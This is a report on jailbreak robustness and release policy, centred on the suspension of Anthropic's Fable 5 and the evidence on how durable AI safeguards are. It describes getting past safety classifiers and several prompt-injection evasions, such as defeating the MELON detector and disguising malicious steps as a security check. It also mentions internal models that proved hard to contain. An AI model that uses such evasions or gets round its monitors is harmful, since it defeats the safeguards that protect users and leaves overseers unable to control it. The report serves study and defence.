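In April 2026, Anthropic set a more specific condition for wider release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to some cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse".

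On 9 June, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release" and launched Fable 5. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The two products differ mostly in the classifiers around the model. When they detect a request about hacking, or almost anything in biology and chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

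Anthropic had two months to meet its condition, and it partly made up for the short time by setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but most of the people they stopped must have been innocent. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, a million sessions would include 100 malicious ones. A 5% trigger rate would block 50,000 sessions, so at least 499 of every 500 blocked sessions would be harmless. Anthropic conceded that this would frustrate people and said it would narrow the classifiers later.

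Anthropic had considerable evidence for its confidence. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, without producing a universal jailbreak. One outside partner asked Fable 5 for help with cyberattacks, both directly and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it never complied. However, before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with some of the most experienced testers of advanced models, had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

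The launch post also said that Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. The company aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they did large-scale harm. As with Claude in Chrome, the condition had no numerical threshold. Anthropic met it by its own measure, with more outside testing than most release conditions have had.

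Some later outside evidence supports that verdict. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. In late July, it reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, whereas the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's classifiers by then, so the result is weaker evidence about the version it launched in June.

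### The order of 12 June

The first public claim of a jailbreak came almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker said he had jailbroken the model using only prompts, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

The government acted on a different report. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

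Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Willison (2026) logged the last reply just before 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, no government had previously caused the suspension of general access to an AI model.

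Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations. Limiting access to these organisations gave some protection that a classifier could not. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

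### The new classifier

Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a classifier trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique over 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

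Anthropic presented this as a fix for a single technique, similar to Microsoft's claim about EchoLeak. It expected people to find more jailbreaks and opened a new programme for reporting them.

The repair also made the product worse for honest users. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already found the first version too restrictive. Some now also complained that basic biology questions were blocked.

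It is doubtful that the new classifier adds much security. When it blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. An attacker could therefore get the answer from Opus 4.8 unless that model's safeguards refused. The classifier may still help if it catches related techniques that would have brought out abilities only Fable 5 has.

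### "No universal jailbreak" and "a jailbreak"

Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, while Amazon reported a bypass. Both could be right, partly because the statements concern jailbreaks of different breadth. Fable 5 could have dozens of narrow jailbreaks, each allowing one kind of forbidden request, without having a universal one.

Anthropic also separates jailbreaks by how harmful the unlocked behaviour is. The classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests, so a user can get past them and receive only harmless output. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and puts Amazon's finding in that category. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing one type of malicious software.

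A search that finds no universal jailbreak shows only that any that exist are hard to find. If skilled testers came across universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be e^(−1,000/T), where T is the average number of hours needed to find one. That chance is 5% when T is about 334. So 1,000 fruitless hours are compatible with a universal jailbreak that takes an average of 334 hours to find, which ten people could put in over less than two working weeks. An expert also achieves far more in an hour than a beginner, so the total number of hours is hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing.

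Anthropic itself said on 12 June that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that someone would probably find universal ones eventually. The launch announcement did not mean that nobody could jailbreak Fable 5, though a headline about "robust" safeguards made it easy to read it that way.

### How long experts need

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Its testers pose as attackers and measure how long they need to find an attack that reliably gets answers that the developer's policy forbids and that are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart and finds that the second took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak.

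| Reported | What the testers attacked | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a publicly known technique |
| December 2025 | System released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new technique |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, cyber misuse | None found, but progress in a brief first test |

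The figures for biological misuse come from one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who works at the institute, also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Greater capability did little to protect a model, as differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the systems in a public attack competition.

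The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers the same tests, in which a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

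In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Was the suspension justified?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, which programmers do every day. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so foreigners without access to Fable 5 could still find them. At least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic added that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases by every leading developer.

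The UK institute's results support this last point. If testers can find a universal jailbreak in every system they try, no developer could pass a test that forbids even narrow jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market after testers found a universal jailbreak for it, even though its hacking ability was similar to Mythos Preview's.

The government's reasons are much less clear. Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the national security concern and that officials supplied only verbal evidence. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive* cites a report by the news site Axios that the administration was worried about a way around the classifiers covering cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. If so, officials may have been more concerned about what others could extract than about what Amazon already had.

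That would be a reasonable worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The public had access to it through filters, and a small hole in a filter can be the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that this bypass revealed nothing special, but a variant of the technique might not have been equally harmless, and on 12 June nobody had had time to find out. A short suspension while experts checked would have been easier to defend than a recall based on the finding alone.

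Anthropic's 12 June account also omitted the exploit code, describing the findings as a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later described exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so in that one case the safeguards appear to have failed at something they were designed to do. The failure did little harm because other models could do the same, but that defence is different from saying that the model did nothing it shouldn't have.

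Outside commentators mostly sided with Anthropic, or at least opposed how the government had acted. Willison called the order "nuts". *Fable's Return and Fallout* questioned whether governments should intervene in releases at all, and said that any intervention should follow a predictable process with known standards. Its publisher's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig did not take a side on the jailbreak, but called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality.

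The public evidence favors Anthropic's argument about Amazon's finding, and so does the way the dispute ended. The government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic blocked one technique and promised officials earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Anthropic still said that more jailbreaks would follow, so officials evidently had not required complete resistance to jailbreaks for release. But Anthropic is the source for most of what is known about the report and the comparison tests, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share.

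### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and SecurityBrief UK reported on a first version on 3 July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

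In the draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. If assessors find on the first question that the jailbreak adds nothing, they stop scoring and set the level at CJS-0, however easy or widespread the technique is.

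Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Such a jailbreak scores zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding would presumably score zero as well, if Anthropic's comparison tests are right. Anthropic proposed this scale weeks after the government suspended Fable 5, and it has some interest in a scale that gives the cause of the suspension a very low score. The principle is still sound, since blocking Fable 5 from doing what Haiku 4.5 will do protects nobody.

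A larger problem is that the same jailbreak gets a lower score as rival models improve, even though the attacks it enables are just as damaging. The scale measures how much one company's failure adds to the danger, so it could miss a danger the whole industry has created. If several companies released models that could all be tricked into attacking a bank, each could say that its own jailbreak added little to what the others already allowed.

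Many people compared the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. In *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Resilient Cyber recommended that practitioners pay close attention to the proposal and looked for lessons in two decades of experience with such scores. Unlike a software flaw, which usually behaves the same way each time, a jailbreak may work on one attempt in fifty and stop working after a classifier update.

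By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had taken up the idea and proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The rating remains a proposal, and agreeing on a score would not by itself settle when a government should suspend a model.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has reported jailbreaks to several developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee to act. A shared scale for scoring jailbreaks would give both sides the same questions to argue about, but the developer would still make the final decision on the scores unless an outsider could also run the comparison tests.

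## Outside evidence on how fast flaws are fixed and who checks

In November 2026 two Stanford University researchers published an estimate of how long a language model's flaws usually last, which people can't judge from the promises they remember. The estimate was based on flaws described in research papers, whether or not a company had promised to fix them.

### How long a published weakness lasts

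Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original tests on 20 newer models, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the results and used it to estimate how much of the original effect remained on 30 September 2026. An effect as strong as in the original paper scores 1, and one that has vanished scores 0. They call a finding "expired" if it scores 0.2 or less.

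| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, invented software packages, hallucinations in niche fields |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring their own work as judges, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

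The clearest success is the drop in invented citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that the models rarely invented citations. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate for the best models as at or near zero.

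The AI weaknesses that later disappeared lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to Gubailovsky (2026) in the Russian magazine TechInsider. The shortest-lived, a tendency to reason too long about simple arithmetic, disappeared in six weeks.

The 16-month average is easy to misread because it counts only weaknesses that have expired. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication. If weaknesses disappeared at a constant rate, half would be gone after about 33 months, roughly twice the 16-month average.

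This gives a rough base rate for judging the forecasts of 2023. The Metaculus question about hallucination was whether it would fall fivefold within about 27 months of GPT-4's launch, and Queen and Zou use the same fivefold threshold for "expired". At the same constant rate, about 44% of weaknesses would expire in that time. Metaculus forecasters still put the chance at 80% six months before the deadline, and the question resolved No. A forecaster who started from 44% would have been less wrong, though nobody could have known this base rate in 2023 and one question can't confirm it.

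The base rate rests on only fifty findings. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of expired findings could be between about 30% and 58%. The sample also isn't random, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited papers, which tend to report striking effects. Striking results are often partly luck, so some of these effects would probably have shrunk on a second test even with the same models.

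Repeating the original prompts makes the comparison fair, but developers have had years to train on well-known examples such as the number of r's in "strawberry". A model can improve on the published example without improving as much on related tasks. Less than a year before Queen and Zou's cut-off date, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search gave a faulty reference for 39% of its claims on the harder research questions in the HalluHard benchmark.

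The threshold also suits some flaws better than others. A jailbreak that worked 90% of the time in the original paper would count as expired once it worked 18% of the time. That would be a large improvement, but a system isn't secure if a known attack still works on almost one attempt in five. Jailbreaks and prompt injection have not reached even this threshold. Tests that reuse old attacks are also likely to understate both problems, because attackers can invent new ones.

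### Twelve defences, retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), fourteen researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% against most of the 12 defences.

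The automated attacks all work similarly. A program proposes attacks, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the most promising attacks to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

The broken defences fall into four groups, one of which adds instructions to the prompt. An example is prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model still follows it. As few as 1% of a fixed set of old attacks succeeded against this type of defence, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a security check that the model had to complete before carrying out the user's request. Repeating the request didn't help, because the model treated those steps as part of carrying it out.

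Other developers trained the model itself on examples of attacks. For one such defence, MetaSecAlign, the developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. A third group used separate detectors to screen text for attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested four of these, and the most resistant still let through 71% of attacks.

The fourth group relies on keeping a secret from the attacker. A defence called MELON runs the task twice, the second time with instructions only to summarise what the model has read. If the model tries to take the same action in both runs, the instruction must have come from the text rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can add a line telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it is writing a summary. The second run then doesn't repeat the action, and MELON raises no alarm. Adding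 this line raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

These figures don't describe what an ordinary user would face. Nasr and colleagues used ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what it would cost. In the detector tests, their program had access to the detector's confidence level, which an outsider usually doesn't. They also tested most defences one at a time, whereas a commercial product combines several. They still think detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

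Their results are better evidence about claims of safety. An attack success rate near zero means very little if the attacks were written before the defence existed. Even a good test can only, in their words, "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Anthropic used an adaptive attacker for its 1.4% figure in November 2025, but the rate for the same set-up rose to 16.7% when the company changed the test.

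In one comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. OpenAI got the opposite result in 2026, when GPT-Red far outperformed the company's human red-teamers. The comparisons differ in many ways, including how many people took part, but together they suggest that a developer should test with both automated tools and people.

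### Robustness in an early forecasting contest

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers saw signs that robustness might improve more slowly than other abilities. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest to forecast scores on four benchmarks. Three measured ordinary ability, and the fourth measured how often a model could still classify small pictures correctly after an attacker slightly altered the pixels to fool it.

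| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | School, university and professional exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only one of the four where progress fell short of forecasts. In mathematics, models reached in one year roughly the level forecasters had expected in four. Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving faster than safety.

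A shortfall of 3.8 points on one benchmark in one year is weak evidence, but the gap widened later. Models now solve nearly all the MATH problems. On the altered pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues reached only about 74% in 2024, when models could already classify almost all the unaltered ones. Falling attack rates for Claude and GPT-6 Astra show that language models have become more robust since then, though the picture benchmark can't be used to measure how much.

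### Why an adversary matters

This is partly because an attacker looks for the cases a model gets wrong, while an ordinary user comes across them by accident. Suppose a developer reduces a model's failure rate from 10% to 1%. If the failures are hallucinations, users will see a tenth as many. But an attacker needs only one success, and if attempts are independent, he has a 90% chance of getting it within 22 attempts at the old rate and within 230 at the new one. That tenfold increase may not be enough protection if a language model can write the attempts.

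Attackers also respond to repairs. When a developer trains a model to ignore one style of injection, attackers have a reason to look for another. By contrast, training a model to count the three r's in "strawberry" produces a lasting improvement, because the word doesn't change.

The distinction isn't absolute, because an ordinary error can become a security flaw. Models sometimes hallucinate the names of software packages, and criminals can then publish malicious code under those names. Defenders can also ban users who make hundreds of attempts, and use automated attackers to find weaknesses first. The UK AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold increase between two systems in the expert effort an attack required, which shows that attacks can become much harder. Adversaries can therefore be expected to make progress slower and less certain, but not to prevent it entirely.

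The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because language models don't separate instructions from data. The centre doesn't sell AI models, so it has no commercial reason to play the problem down, though a security agency may lean towards caution. Its forecast is also almost impossible to prove wrong because it says only "may never", and it would get no verdict if a company had made it.

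The warning is more useful as design advice. Poireault reports that six months later Ariel Fogel called the problem unsolved for the same reason, and warned that most organisations were "deploying agents faster than they can govern them". Fogel also cited a rule from Meta that an agent should have no more than two parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" in any session without human approval. An organisation can follow that rule today, whether or not anyone ever solves prompt injection.

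### Outside studies arrive late

Independent researchers could check developers' claims, but they usually publish too late to influence a release. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examines 1,845 publications that compared language models. Half appeared at least 15.6 months after the release of the model they tested. The delay has grown since 2023, when the median was about eight months. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models that were at least a year old.

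A study of the Claude in Chrome pilot that took the usual time to publish would have come out after Anthropic opened the extension to every paid plan and ended the beta.

Turner gives the example of a paper published in April 2026 that found students did better than generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The study used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner accepts its design and results but objects to drawing general conclusions about AI from them. Queen and Zou avoided the delay of peer review by putting their paper straight on the web.

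Studies that appear late can lead readers to think a flaw is still present after developers have fixed it, or to trust an old reassurance about a product that has changed. Automated tests take days instead of months, but their results also go out of date, because a model's robustness "moves in both directions between versions", as *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concludes.

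The most timely outside checks have come from organisations that developers gave early access, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5 before its launch. These testers depend on the developer for access, and usually for permission to publish details. Companies such as Zenity can attack a product without permission, but only once it is on sale.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to have both insiders and outsiders test their systems before release. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on whether their public statements showed they were keeping these commitments. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

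The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing in public would also score zero, so the scores measure how much outsiders can confirm and set a lower limit on how much the companies did. Still, outsiders could not confirm about half of the last set of promises, which is discouraging for anyone deciding whether to trust the next promise.

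The next set of promises came on 29 September 2026, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

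| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for those controls within the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

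These promises are easier to judge than most of the companies' promises about hallucination or prompt injection, because each company either will or won't have hired an auditor by New Year's Day. The promise about the board is weaker, since a company that only has to "aim" for a meeting can miss the date and still say it kept its word.

The deadlines, though, are for setting up checks, not for passing them. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will choose their own auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, but financial auditors follow legally recognised standards, and shareholders can read their opinion. The published commitments include neither an outside standard nor a duty to publish.

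It is also unclear how far the accord covers the flaws that users of agents face. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could reasonably apply that to an agent hijacked by an email, but less easily to a chatbot that invents a court case. A company could meet all five deadlines and still release an agent that fails 20% of prompt injection tests.

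### Doubts among staff

A developer's own employees are often best placed to judge its forecasts. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

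OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but added that a model isn't safe just because a company keeps it internal. Neither company said what would have to change before it released the models.

"Many" employees could mean a majority or a vocal minority, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The report is about unreleased models, so it doesn't show that staff think the products now on sale are unsafe. Still, these employees' doubts deserve more weight than similar doubts from a competitor, because they have seen test results that outsiders haven't and have a financial interest in their employers' success.

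A public dispute over whether staff can share what they know with outside testers began that October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

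The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has good reason to control sensitive information, since details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Employees can break a sensible rule with good motives, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people whose message it dislikes. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to outside evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators, which would also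 protect its secrets.

### What developers stand to gain and lose

A developer has reasons to release early and to sound confident. Customers may sign up with whichever company launches first, and a delay gives rivals time to catch up. A developer also loses little when an optimistic forecast fails, especially if the forecast contained no number. Suleyman predicted that hallucinations would be largely gone by 2025, and Microsoft put him in charge of its AI business in 2024, before that date arrived.

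Companies also face pressure to fix flaws before release. The Munich court held Google responsible for false statements in its AI summaries, and Apple paid $250 million over features it had advertised too soon. A company with an established brand can lose customers who have trusted it for years. Developers also see their own failed tests, so they often know about a problem before anyone else and can delay the release.

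Liability restrains a company only to the extent that the company pays for the harm. Suppose that launching a month early would earn a developer $50 million but carry a 10% chance of a breach that does $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, twice the gain, so launching early is a bad idea overall. But if users and other businesses would bear two-thirds of the damage, the developer's expected loss is only about $33 million. It still profits on average, so even honest, well-informed executives could launch too early.

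Liability can also give companies a reason not to publish their failure rates, or even measure them, because a lawyer could use a published rate to show that the company knew about a danger. Amazon suffered little for not disclosing Alexa+'s error rate, while Anthropic gave its critics numbers to quote when it published the 11.2% and 16.7% rates. If courts and customers punish companies more for disclosing bad results than for withholding them, companies will disclose less.

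Developers may be the best forecasters of their own products because they have inside knowledge, but that knowledge also lets them choose which results to share. Readers can allow for this by asking whether a statement helps the company sell. When OpenAI launched a product exposed to prompt injection, its head of information security called the problem unsolved. That statement might put customers off, so it is easier to believe than a claim that a flaw will soon be gone. The test isn't perfect, because a disclaimer may also protect a company in court.

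### Making a forecast checkable

Outsiders can score a forecast without arguing about its meaning if it includes a number, a date, a fixed test and an outside tester. A forecast with no date can never be proved wrong. Anthropic's condition for Claude in Chrome gave no number, and the test changed before general availability. Even an honest company that runs its own test can overlook attacks that an outsider would try.

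If a test for flaws that attackers can exploit always uses the same list of attacks, developers will train against the list, and the score will improve faster than security does. It is better to keep the test's rules the same and let the attacks change. For example, a developer might promise that by 30 June 2027, testers it did not choose would have 500 hours and a full description of its defences, and that fewer than 1% of their attacks would succeed against the product with its default settings.

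Even this needs a large enough test. If attempts were independent, testers would need 299 attempts without a success to say with 95% confidence that the true success rate was below 1%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the result would also depend on the testers' skill.

The time testers need to find a reliable attack may therefore be a better measure than the share of attempts that succeed. The UK AI Security Institute already measures universal jailbreaks this way. If a company promises that no expert team will find one in 500 hours, others can check whether the promise was kept, and a customer or government can estimate roughly how much time an attacker would need. Such a promise would also have given officials and Anthropic a shared standard to argue from in June 2026, when the government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 over a single narrow jailbreak.

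Such promises would require developers to give testers early access to the product and details of its defences, which could leak, and rivals could use a public failure in their advertising. A company acting alone takes these risks while its competitors keep promising improvement in general terms. The six companies in the White House accord could avoid that disadvantage by adopting the same test together, and the minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 would be an obvious place to include it.
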